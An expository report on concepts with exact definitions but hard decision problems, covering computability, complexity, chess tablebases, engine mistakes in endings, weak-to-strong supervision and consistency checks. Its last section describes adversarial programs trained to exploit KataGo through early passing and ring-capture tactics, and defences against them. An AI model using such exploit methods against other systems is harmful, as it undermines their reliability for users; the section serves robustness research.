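# Concepts that are easy to define and provably hard to decide in games, programs and mathematics

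## Knowing what a concept means and being able to decide its instances

Some concepts have exact definitions that a person can learn in minutes, but nobody has a workable method for telling which things fall under them. Examples are "White can force a win from this chess position", "this program eventually stops" and "this statement about the whole numbers is true". Each definition determines the correct answer, but finding that answer is a separate problem. Computability theory, which began in the 1930s, is the study of which questions a mechanical method can answer at all. Computational complexity theory, which grew out of it in the 1960s, is the study of how much time and memory finding the answers requires. The same gap appears in machine learning, where researchers train a system on correct answers for some cases, usually small or easy ones, and then want to know what it has learned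 about the rest.

In this report, a *concept* is a property with an exact definition that covers infinitely many objects and has a yes-or-no answer (or win, draw, loss) for each. Each object, such as a position or a program, is an *instance*, and the correct answer for it is its *label*.

### Three definitions

Chess, Go and many simpler games have two players who move in turn, with no dice and no hidden information. The *game value* v(s) of a position s is the result when both sides play perfectly, seen by the player about to move: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. If the game is already over at s, the rules supply v(s). Otherwise

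v(s) = the maximum, over all legal moves, of −v(next position).

The formula has a minus sign because the opponent moves next, and what is good for the opponent is bad for the mover. To apply it, one starts from finished games and works back towards the opening, a method called *backward induction*. Textbooks often credit this method to Ernst Zermelo's early analysis of chess, but MacTutor's *Mathematics and Chess* rejects that attribution and dates it to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1953. If positions can repeat indefinitely, the rules must also fix a result for a game that never ends, normally a draw.

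The formula can be applied to a small game in which two players take turns removing 1, 2 or 3 counters from a heap, and whoever takes the last one wins. Fraenkel (1996) uses the same game, under the name Scoring, in *Scenic Trails Ascending from Sea-Level Nim to Alpine Chess*. An empty heap is a loss for the player to move, since the opponent has just taken the last counter, so v(0) = −1. Heaps of 1, 2 and 3 are wins, because the player to move can leave 0. A heap of 4 is a loss, because every move leaves 1, 2 or 3. Heaps of 5, 6 and 7 are wins, because the player to move can leave 4. A heap of 8 is a loss, because every move leaves 5, 6 or 7.

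| Heap | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value for the player to move | loss | win | win | win | loss | win | win | win | loss |

The losing heaps are the multiples of 4, because whenever a player takes i from one, the opponent can take 4 − i and leave another multiple of 4, until nothing is left. One division therefore replaces the whole backward calculation. Dividing 1,000,002 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so a heap of that size is a win and the winning move is to take two, even though playing the game out would require more than 300,000 moves.

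*Halting* is a property of a program together with its input. A program halts on an input if, given as much memory as it needs, it stops after finitely many steps.

*Truth* here applies to sentences about the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, built from addition, multiplication, equality, the words "and", "or" and "not", and the phrases "for every number" and "there is a number". "For every n, A(n)" is true when A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all true, and "there is an n such that A(n)" is true when at least one of them is. One such sentence is "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", which a schoolchild can understand and check for 10 or 100.

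### Decision procedures and their absence

A *decision procedure* for a concept is an algorithm that always stops and gives the correct label for every instance. A concept is *undecidable* if it has no decision procedure, however slow. A concept meets the weaker condition of being *semi-decidable* if some algorithm confirms every yes-instance but may run forever on a no-instance.

David Hilbert expected every mathematical problem to be solvable, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004), Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that some are not. Halting is semi-decidable, since one can run the program and report if it stops, but Turing proved that it has no decision procedure. Truth about the whole numbers is not even semi-decidable, since it follows from the work of Gödel and Alfred Tarski that no algorithm confirms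 all the true sentences and only those. Turing's theorem concerns one kind of idealized machine, and extending it to every mechanical method requires Church's thesis, which is not a theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists good evidence for the thesis, chiefly that many independently designed models of computation compute the same functions.

The undecidability of halting does not by itself prevent us from working out whether a particular program halts. A checker that answers "halts", "runs forever" or "unknown" can exist and never be wrong. One that always answers "unknown" would qualify, so the interesting question is how rarely a better checker needs to give that answer.

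Theorists compare the difficulty of concepts by *reduction*, a mechanical translation of each instance of one problem into an instance of another whose label gives the label of the original. For example, a program can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first even number that is not the sum of two primes. The program halts exactly when the sentence "every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes" is false, so a decision procedure for halting would settle the sentence without any number theory. In general, if A reduces to B, then B is at least as hard as A, apart from the computation needed for the translation.

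### Four classes of decidable problems

Many concepts have decision procedures that take too many steps for anyone to finish. Complexity theory classifies these concepts by how the worst-case number of steps grows with n, the length of the written instance.

The class *P* holds the problems that some algorithm decides in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n. Deciding whether two numbers share a common factor is in *P*, because Euclid's algorithm needs at most about five divisions per decimal digit. *EXPTIME* allows far more steps, up to 2 raised to a fixed power of n. Polynomial-time problems are conventionally called feasible, but this convention is rough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it counts n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps as feasible and 2 to the power 0.000001n as infeasible, although the second algorithm would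 be faster for any input people care about.

A problem is in *NP* if every yes-instance has a short *certificate*, evidence that lets a checker confirm the label in polynomial time. It is in *coNP* if every no-instance has one. A tour of Sweden shows how much harder it can be to confirm a no than a yes. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts that in March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places with a length of 855,597 units. His tour is a certificate that a tour of at most 855,597 exists, because anyone with the map data can add up the distances. There is no tour of at most 855,596, but no single tour can show that. Researchers needed until May 2004, and the equivalent of about 85 years on one processor, to rule out every shorter route. Other problems have short certificates for both answers. If the question is whether a number has a divisor below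 some limit, the certificate is the divisor itself when there is one and the number's complete prime factorization when there is not.

P is contained in both NP and coNP, which are both contained in EXPTIME. A problem in NP is *NP-complete* if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently found the standard example, satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. The general form of the Swedish tour question is also NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for either problem would give one for every problem in NP.

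### Hardness as a theorem and hardness as an assumption

Some problems are provably hard. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used a variant of Turing's halting argument to prove that sufficiently more time always lets machines decide more problems. It follows that P is strictly smaller than EXPTIME. Therefore, if every problem in EXPTIME can be reduced in polynomial time to a given problem, that problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. Chess on an n×n board is one such problem.

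Satisfiability has not yet been proved hard to decide. Its hardness depends on the assumption that P ≠ NP, which was still open in early December 2026. Experts disagree about how long it will stay open. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow told new readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon. A week earlier, Aaronson (2026) had written in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that, for the first time, a proof of P ≠ NP felt near.

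The distinction between the two kinds of hardness matters because the assumptions can fail, and in 2026 several did. Two of these had been widely used to derive further hardness results. The first was that finding three numbers with sum zero among n numbers (3SUM) takes essentially n² steps, and the second was that finding all shortest paths in a network of n points takes essentially n³. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995, using an algorithm discovered by Anthropic's model Claude. Many problems had counted as hard only because one of these two problems reduces to them, and they lost that support. Within weeks, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, gave a different fast algorithm for 3SUM and refuted the analogous hypothesis for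 sums of any fixed odd number of terms.

OpenAI and Anthropic also announced algorithms in October 2026 that refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that satisfiability takes exponential time in the number of variables even when each clause of the formula has only three terms. This does not disprove P ≠ NP, because a running time can be less than exponential and still grow faster than any polynomial. The algorithms probably change little in practice. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat the solvers engineers already use.

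Assumptions can also be proved later. In November 2026 Anthropic proved Leslie Valiant's conjecture from the 1970s that no family of polynomial-size circuits of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a sum of products of matrix entries. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives the new lower bound on circuit size as 2 to the power of a constant times (log n)^(4/3), which is larger than any polynomial but well short of exponential. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a proof later the same day. The result is the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP but does not imply it.

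### Why no theorem covers one chessboard

All these hardness results, proved or assumed, apply to families of instances that grow without limit. They don't apply to a finite set of instances, because a table of answers decides it. An 8×8 chessboard allows finitely many positions, so a table of all their game values exists mathematically. Looking up an entry takes a bounded number of steps, and the theorem about n×n chess has no consequences for it. Nobody could build the full table, because the universe is too small and computers are too slow, but those limits are physical. Similarly, for programs of at most a hundred characters, some finite table correctly lists which ones halt. Turing's theorem rules out a single algorithm that produces the right table for every length.

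Fraenkel notes that the hardness proofs for chess, checkers, Go and similar games rely on middle or late positions that the prover has carefully constructed. People start from a simple, symmetric position, and deciding who wins from there might be easier. In Hex, a board game of connecting opposite sides, a short argument shows that the first player can win from the empty board, but it doesn't indicate how.

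A large number of possible moves is also poor evidence that a game is hard. In a later article, Fraenkel observes that nim, a game of taking counters from several heaps, can have more moves than chess even at moderate sizes, yet it has a very easy winning strategy. We think 8×8 chess is hard because a great many people have looked for a shortcut and nobody has found one, which is decent evidence but not a proof.

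### Labels that fit the wrong concept

A learner needs labeled examples, and for concepts like these some labels are easier to get than others. Backward induction gives exact values for small positions. Running a program shows that it halts if it stops soon enough, but showing that it runs forever takes a further argument. Checking individual numbers can refute a false "for every number" statement but cannot prove a true one.

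Suppose a learner is trained on the counter-taking game with labels only for heaps of 1, 2 and 3, all of which are wins. The rule "every heap is a win" fits these labels and takes no computation, but it fails at 4 and is wrong for 25 of the heaps from 1 to 100. More labels for the same three heaps would not expose the mistake. A label for heap 4 would, but the rule "every heap except 4 is a win" would then fit every heap up to 7 and fail at 8.

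"Every heap is a win" is a *surrogate concept*, one that is easier to compute than the intended concept and agrees with it on the labelled instances. It fits all three labels but contradicts the definition. Someone who knows the rules of the game can work out from heaps 1, 2 and 3 in a few seconds that heap 4 is not a win, without being given its label. Knowing what "win" means is therefore different from having seen some wins, which is not enough to decide heap 4.

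Labels may also be wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a project at OpenAI, studied *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a less capable model labels the training data for a more capable one. They had in mind a future in which humans must supervise systems that outperform them. The experiment has three steps. Train a small model on correct labels, and let it label fresh examples. Train a large model, the student, on those imperfect labels. Then train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see what it can do with good teaching; its score is the *strong ceiling*. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) compares the three scores:

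PGR = (student − supervisor) / (strong ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 85%, then PGR is 15/25, or 0.6. A student that does no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, and nearly 80% after they added a training term that favoured confident predictions.

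"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" argues that a student can be more accurate than the labels it learns from because a large model already has much of the relevant knowledge from its earlier training on text, so weak labels need only draw it out. The paper also gives two reasons for caution. That text contains a great deal of competent human work on similar tasks, which may make the knowledge unusually easy to draw out. Imitating human supervisors, including their errors, may also be easier for future systems than imitating small models was for these students. A student that only imitates its supervisor does no better than the supervisor. In the counter-taking game, for example, a supervisor that calls every heap a win is right on 75 of the heaps from 1 to 100. A student that copies it also scores 75, so its PGR is 0.

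The same work describes a variant, *easy-to-hard generalization*, in which the supervisor gives reliable labels for easy examples and none for hard ones. This is closer to the situation with game value, halting and arithmetic truth, where small cases often have exact labels. In both setups, the strong ceiling and the student's score both require correct labels, so an experimenter can compute PGR only on instances that somebody has already decided.

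## Chess endings with exact labels, and the mistakes engines make in them

Chess is provably hard as the board grows, but on the ordinary 8×8 board programmers have calculated exact game values for almost a quadrillion positions with few pieces left. Researchers have compared these values with the moves chess programs, or *engines*, make to see how close strong play comes to perfect play.

### The theorem about n×n chess

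In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding who wins from a given position in chess on an n×n board is *EXPTIME-complete*. This means that the problem belongs to EXPTIME and that every problem in EXPTIME reduces to it in polynomial time. *Playing Games with Algorithms* describes this version of chess, in which each side has one king and the numbers of pawns, bishops, rooks and queens grow as a fractional power of n. The pieces may start anywhere, and knights are unnecessary for the proof.

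On an n × n board, each of the n² squares is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so there are at most 2 × 13^(n²) positions, counting whose turn it is. A program can list them all and work backwards from the checkmates to find the result of each in exponential time.

For the second half, Fraenkel and Lichtenstein translated a different game, G₃, into chess. Zhang (2022) outlines the construction in *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems*. In G₃, two players each own a set of true-or-false variables, and on each turn a player must flip exactly one of their own. Each player has a losing formula, and loses if it is true after their own move. The formula is a list of clauses, each with up to twelve conditions, and it is true when all the conditions in at least one clause hold. Players can flip the same variable many times, so a game with 20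 variables can pass through about a million settings. Larry Stockmeyer and Ashok Chandra introduced G₃ in 1979, and deciding whether its first player can force a win is EXPTIME-complete.

The chess position imitates G₃ with small groups of pieces called *gadgets*. Each variable has a controller gadget, in which a player flips the variable by moving a rook. The controller also holds queens, and the variable's current value determines which exits they can use. If Black's losing formula is true and it is White's turn, White's queens can leave through the open exits and reach the gadgets for the clauses of that formula. One of them can then move on to a final gadget and checkmate the black king. Black's queens can do the same when White's formula is true. White therefore has a forced win in the chess position exactly when the first player has one in G₃. Zhang replaced only the final gadget and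 proved that selfmate, in which White tries to force Black to give checkmate, is equally hard.

The theorem therefore shows that n×n chess has no polynomial-time algorithm, and its proof does not rely on any conjecture. Any polynomial-time method that always gives an answer must be wrong on infinitely many positions, because if it were wrong on only finitely many, adding a list of exceptions would make it correct. The same is true of trained networks if a single polynomial-time program produces the network for every board size. The theorem does not show how common the misjudged positions are.

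The unconditional result also requires games of unlimited length. As Zhang recounts, James Storer proved in 1983 that deciding whether White can win within k moves is complete for PSPACE when k is polynomial in n. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and it is assumed, but not proved, to differ from P. The fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, limits the length of a game. If n×n chess has such a rule, it belongs to PSPACE, and the unconditional proof no longer applies.

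### Working backwards from checkmate

The exponential method in the easy half of the proof is also how programmers label real endings. They call it *retrograde analysis*, and it is backward induction adapted to a game in which positions can repeat. For a chosen set of pieces, it works as follows:

1. List every legal position of those pieces, with each side to move.
2. Mark every checkmate as a loss for the side to move. For moves that capture a piece or promote a pawn, take the value of the new position from tables built earlier.
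3. Mark a position as a win if at least one move leads to a loss for the opponent.
4. Mark a position as a loss if it has legal moves and all of them lead to wins for the opponent.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes. Every position still unmarked is a draw.

Suppose White has a king on g6 and a queen on a7, Black has only a king on g8, and it is Black's turn. (Letters give the column and numbers the row.) Black can move only to h8 or f8. If the king goes to h8, the queen checkmates on g7, and if it goes to f8, the queen checkmates on f7. The analysis needs only the rules of chess, not chess judgement. It first marks the two checkmates, then marks the positions with the king on h8 or f8 and White to move as wins for White, and finally marks the original position as a loss for Black. When there are no captures or promotions, each round adds one half-move (a move by one player), so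 the table can also record the distance to mate.

### Which endings have labels

Programmers store these values in *tablebases*. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free tables for seven pieces, counting the kings. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof's announcement on the chess site Lichess, reports 423,836,835,667,331 distinct legal seven-piece positions. The computation took five months, and the files occupy 18.4 terabytes, about 0.35 bits per position. In the longest of these endings, Black can delay White's winning capture for 1,034 half-moves.

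There are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ legal positions with eight pieces, roughly 90 times as many as with seven, and no full tables are in prospect. Marc Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas have released a partial table, described in Lichess' *Op1*, that covers eight-piece positions with an *opposing pair*. This is a white pawn and a black pawn facing each other on the same file, so that neither can promote until one side captures something. The table leaves out very lopsided endings in which one side has only a king and one pawn.

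Eight-piece positions with an opposing pair, meaning a white and a black pawn that face each other on the same file, could be labelled first because their values depend on few other tables. A pawn can promote to any of four pieces, so a complete eight-piece set has to start with the endings that have no pawns, then add those with one pawn, and so on up to six. For example, king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn requires 175 eight-piece endings that promotions can produce. With an opposing pair on the board, every move without a capture leads to another position with an opposing pair, and every capture leads to a seven-piece position that already has a label. The set is also much smaller, because only 120 of the 2,256 ways to place two pawns form an opposing pair.

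The table holds about 5.0 × 10¹⁴ positions, only 1.3% of the legal eight-piece positions, yet about half of the eight-piece endings that occur in real games have an opposing pair. The average labelled position therefore occurs roughly 75 times as often in play as the average unlabelled one. Lichess suggests that opposing pairs are common because a game starts with eight of them and at least one often survives.

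The labelled eight-piece positions are therefore not a random sample. They are closer to real play than randomly arranged pieces would be, but they exclude endings without pawns and endings in which every pawn has a clear file in front of it. An engine's error rate on them could differ considerably from its rate on the other half of the eight-piece endings that players reach.

The labels settled some questions even about endings that experts had studied closely. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, analysts took about thirty years to establish convincingly that only one bishop move would draw. The new table confirms this with a single lookup.

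### Leela's mistakes in small endings

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, and it learns by playing against itself. For each position, its neural network produces a *policy* (a probability for each move) and a *value* (an estimate of the result). In normal play, Leela combines the network with a search of possible continuations. The policy guides the search at first, but the average value found along each line matters more as the search grows.

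Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on endings with three and four pieces. They used only positions in which different moves lead to different results. A *mistake* was any move that changed the game value, either from a win to a draw or loss, or from a draw to a loss. This definition is lenient, because an engine that keeps a won position for ever without making progress commits no mistakes. (Hand-built networks in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) can do better, forcing mate in two of the simplest endings by reading out the distance to it.)

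The team compared an early network, saved after 60 updates from random play, with the strongest one available in May 2021. The table gives the number of mistakes each made, alone and with a search of 400 steps per move. The figures for 1,600 steps come from Haque (2021), a thesis also titled *On the Road to Perfection?*.

| Ending | Positions | Weak network | Weak, 400 steps | Strong network | Strong, 400 steps | Strong, 1,600 steps |
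|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen v. bare king | 20,743 | 109 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen v. queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
| Queen v. rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| Pawn v. pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |
| Pawn v. rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 60,605 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |

Training and search both greatly reduce mistakes. When each side has one pawn, the weak network makes a mistake in 10% of positions and the strong one in 0.44%. With 1,600 search steps, the strong network makes a mistake in about one of every 91,000 positions. It still does not play every position perfectly, even though a tablebase for these endings is small and easy to compute.

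Haque and colleagues then grouped the positions by *decision depth*. For a won position this is the distance to mate, and for a drawn one it is the length of the longest loss that a wrong move would allow. Without search, the strong network made more errors at depths that contain few positions, including some shallow ones. After 400 steps of search, the only remaining errors were at greater depths, and the error rate had no simple relation to depth.

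Search can also temporarily replace a correct move with a mistake. In one position with a king and pawn on each side, the network's policy ranked a winning pawn advance first, but searches of up to 1,600 steps chose a king move that only draws. The network valued the position after the drawing move at 0.146 and the position after the winning move at 0.105. After 2,200 steps, the search began to reach positions in which both pawns had become queens. The network valued those positions at more than 0.99 for White, and from 2,700 steps on, the engine chose the winning move.

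Haque also tested a five-piece ending, queen and rook against queen, using a sample of 830,716 positions. The network alone erred in 1.86% of them, compared with an average of 0.23% over the four-piece endings. With 1,600 steps of search, the rate fell to 0.028%. These results are weak evidence about larger endings, because Haque chose this one partly for its very long wins. Long wins are not always hard to find. Leela immediately chose a winning move in the ending's longest win, which takes 131 half-moves. In another position, the search favored drawing moves from its 37th step until its 80,187th.

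### Stockfish and the five-piece endings

Sadmine, Husna and Müller, in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared Leela 0.29 with Stockfish 15.1, which searches much faster and uses a small neural network. They counted the mistakes each engine made without search. They sampled 1% of the positions in their five-piece endings, where White has two pieces against a single black pawn, besides the kings. The error rates below cover only some of their endings.

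| White v. Black (besides the kings) | Stockfish, won positions | Leela, won positions | Stockfish, drawn positions | Leela, drawn positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen v. nothing | 0.1% | 0.96% | 0% | 0% |
| Queen v. rook | 0.96% | 0.8% | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| Queen and rook v. pawn | 0.26% | 1.14% | 0.54% | 3.44% |
| Bishop and knight v. pawn | 4.34% | 3.36% | 7.5% | 3.55% |

The number of pieces in an ending is a poor guide to its difficulty for engines. Stockfish does better with queen and rook against pawn, a five-piece ending, than with queen against rook, a four-piece one. Across all the endings in the study, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, while Leela made mistakes in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones. In four endings where the two engines had differed clearly, searching 400 positions greatly reduced both engines' mistakes, and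 Leela still made fewer. That comparison probably favors Leela, because Stockfish normally examines millions of positions per second.

The absolute numbers also depend heavily on the setup. Sadmine and colleagues ran both engines at a rating of 2850, Stockfish's highest setting, which probably made Stockfish weaker than usual. Their version of Leela made 173 mistakes with a queen against a bare king, while the strong network in the earlier study made none. Its error rate in won positions with queen against queen was about five times as high as in that study.

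The team also looked at won positions in which White attacks the last black pawn, which a human player would usually take. With queen and rook against pawn, the pawn was under attack in 87% of the positions that Stockfish got wrong but in only 57.5% of those it got right. Sadmine and colleagues also call the shares high for queen and bishop and for queen and knight, but in those endings the pawn was under attack slightly less often in the positions Stockfish got wrong than in those it got right. Only the queen-and-rook result is clearly strange. Stockfish made few mistakes in that ending, but most were in positions that a club player would find easy.

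### What the networks seem to have learned

Unlike a game value, Leela's value output can be any number from −1 to +1, because training moves it towards the average result of Leela's own games from similar positions. If the players in those games never made mistakes, that average would equal the game value. Otherwise, the output predicts the result of play between imperfect players. This prediction is a surrogate concept, though in small endings it usually leads to the right move.

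In one of the case studies by Haque and colleagues, White has a king and a pawn one step from promotion, and Black has a king and a rook. The network gave a higher value to a king move that only draws (0.91) than to one that wins (0.85). The exact values are 0 and 1, respectively. The search did not settle on a winning move until about 12,000 steps.

Intermediate numbers alone don't prove that the network has learned a forecast, because a learner predicting the exact value would also give them when it was uncertain. The errors at sparsely populated depths are better evidence. Someone who applies the definition of a forced win can easily verify a short mate even if similar positions are rare, whereas the network seems to depend more on having trained on similar positions. This explanation is plausible but not established, because Haque and colleagues counted positions in the tablebases and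 left counting how often each kind occurs in Leela's training games to future work. Search partly compensates by looking for later positions that the network evaluates accurately and carrying their values back towards the current one.

### Newer engines

Both studies used engines that are now several versions old. *PAWN* (2026) lists Stockfish 18 as the newest version, with a rating of 3692. Newer Leela networks also choose better moves without search, according to Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), but that comparison used chess puzzles and did not count mistakes in endings. There seem to be no comparable counts for current engines.

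Matches between Stockfish with tablebases and Stockfish without them give indirect evidence of how well it plays endings, because the better an engine plays them, the less it should gain from exact values. *Stockfish github has nice syzygy test* (Jouni, 2020) reported that six-piece tables were worth about 20 rating points in fast games and 10 in slower ones. Stockfish then adopted a neural network, and the Chess Programming Wiki puts the gain for version 15 at only 2.7 points. For version 17.1, *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test* (Uski, 2025) quotes a gain of 1.26 points over 50,000 fast games, with a margin of error of 1.46. *7 piece tablebase gain for Stockfish* (Uski) reports a test with slower games that found a gain of 1.77 ± 1.53 points, though forum members disagreed about whether it used six-piece or seven-piece tables.

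So current Stockfish, with its normal search, rarely loses points for lack of exact values in the endings its games reach. The time spent looking up values may hide some of the tables' benefit. These matches also provide little evidence about unusual endings, since the engines seldom reach them.

### Checking positions that nobody has solved

A normal middlegame position has too many pieces for any tablebase, so researchers cannot count an engine's mistakes there, but they can check whether its evaluations contradict each other. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) compared Leela's evaluations of positions whose true values are unknown but must match, so if the evaluations differ, at least one is wrong.

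They used four checks. Swapping the two sides' pieces and the turn should leave the value for the player to move unchanged. Rotating or reflecting the board should make no difference if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. When a player has only one legal move, making it should not change who is winning. Finally, an engine's evaluation should stay about the same after the move the engine recommends, because the evaluation is supposed to assume best play.

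Leela searched 400 steps per position and gave evaluations from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The rotation and reflection check used artificial positions with the same four pieces on each side. The other positions came from a database of human games.

| Check | Positions | Difference above 0.25 | Difference above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
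| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing a forced move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions are rare, but some are severe. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move its estimate fell to 0%, because White could now force mate. Such contradictions are faults even if Leela has learned only a forecast, since a good forecast should not depend on the board's orientation. The rotation check has the highest failure rate, perhaps because its positions are unlike those in real games. But it also takes the largest difference over seven transformed boards, so it has more chances to find a failure.

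Increasing the search eightfold, to 3,200 steps, reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters positions and keeps those with the largest contradictions. With 1,600 search steps, differences above 0.5 appeared in 0.05% of random positions and in 0.2% to 0.5% of the positions the algorithm found. A low failure rate on random positions therefore does not rule out failures that a deliberate search would find.

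Passing the four checks is much weaker evidence than failing them, because an engine that called every position a draw would pass them all. Proving that an engine's values are exact would require confirming that every finished game is valued correctly and that every other position has the value of its best legal move. If the drawing rules make every game end, backward induction would then guarantee that every value is correct. But this requires visiting every position, a computation nobody can carry out.

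*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) applies similar checks to language models and also scores their accuracy, using Stockfish 16.1's evaluations as the correct answers. Those evaluations are also estimates, and Fluri and colleagues found failures of every kind they checked for in an earlier version of Stockfish.

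## Go and Nim, where strong players misjudge positions

Programs that learn by playing against themselves are far better at Go than any human, even though Go is provably hard on large boards. But programs trained in much the same way play badly in Nim with seven or more heaps, where anyone can work out who is winning with pencil and paper.

In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19×19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. In 1983 J. M. Robson proved that deciding who wins from a given position in n×n Go is EXPTIME-complete, under rules that forbid only the immediate recapture of a single stone.

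KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a policy network, a value network and a search, as Leela does in chess. Its search budget is a number of *visits*, roughly how many positions it examines before each move.

### Beating KataGo with rings of stones

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each program, called an *adversary*, plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own turns. When it looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, but it has no access to the network's weights.

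The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The team then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A second adversary, trained against the repaired program, exploits a different weakness. It lets KataGo build a large ring-shaped group around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

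| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The first two rows are for KataGo with the restriction on passing, and the last two are without it. With 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, and ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. More search reduces the weakness, but no practical amount removes it.

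The adversary plays Go so poorly that human amateurs beat it, but its method is simple enough for people to copy. A Go expert on the team studied its games and then, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot nine free stones. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

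A commenter on *Go has been un-solved*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that KataGo misjudges rings because it has learned a shortcut for counting liberties. In this shortcut, each stone passes information to its neighbours, so the count could go round a ring of stones and include the same liberties twice. The commenter estimated that the shortcut works in more than 99.9% of cases, and was over 70% confident in the general explanation. If this explanation is right, KataGo has learned a substitute for the concept of a safe group that agrees with the real concept in nearly all the games it trained on.

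### Defences against the ring attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against KataGo using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The first was the developers' own approach, which by then used more positions. The second was nine rounds of training an adversary and then training KataGo to beat it. The third was a new Go program built around a *vision transformer*, a network that can compare distant points on the board directly. Some people had blamed the weakness on KataGo's *convolutional*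 network, which combines information from neighbouring points.

The table shows how often an adversary trained against each program won when the program used 65,536 visits. The December 2023 figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research nonprofit FAR.AI.

| Program | Defence | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Training from ring positions | 27% |
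| KataGo, May 2024 | The same, with positions from newer attacks | 56% |
| Modified KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer program | A different kind of network | 78% |

A ring attack still worked against every program in the table, but the rows can't be used to rank the defences because the adversaries had different amounts of training. In the nine-round experiment, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. But the last adversary, trained with about a quarter of the computation used for the final version of KataGo, found a ring that this version misjudged. The rings look only slightly different to humans, who find them equally easy to defend against.

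The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack. Another adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use rings, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. That adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits but did worse against deeper search.

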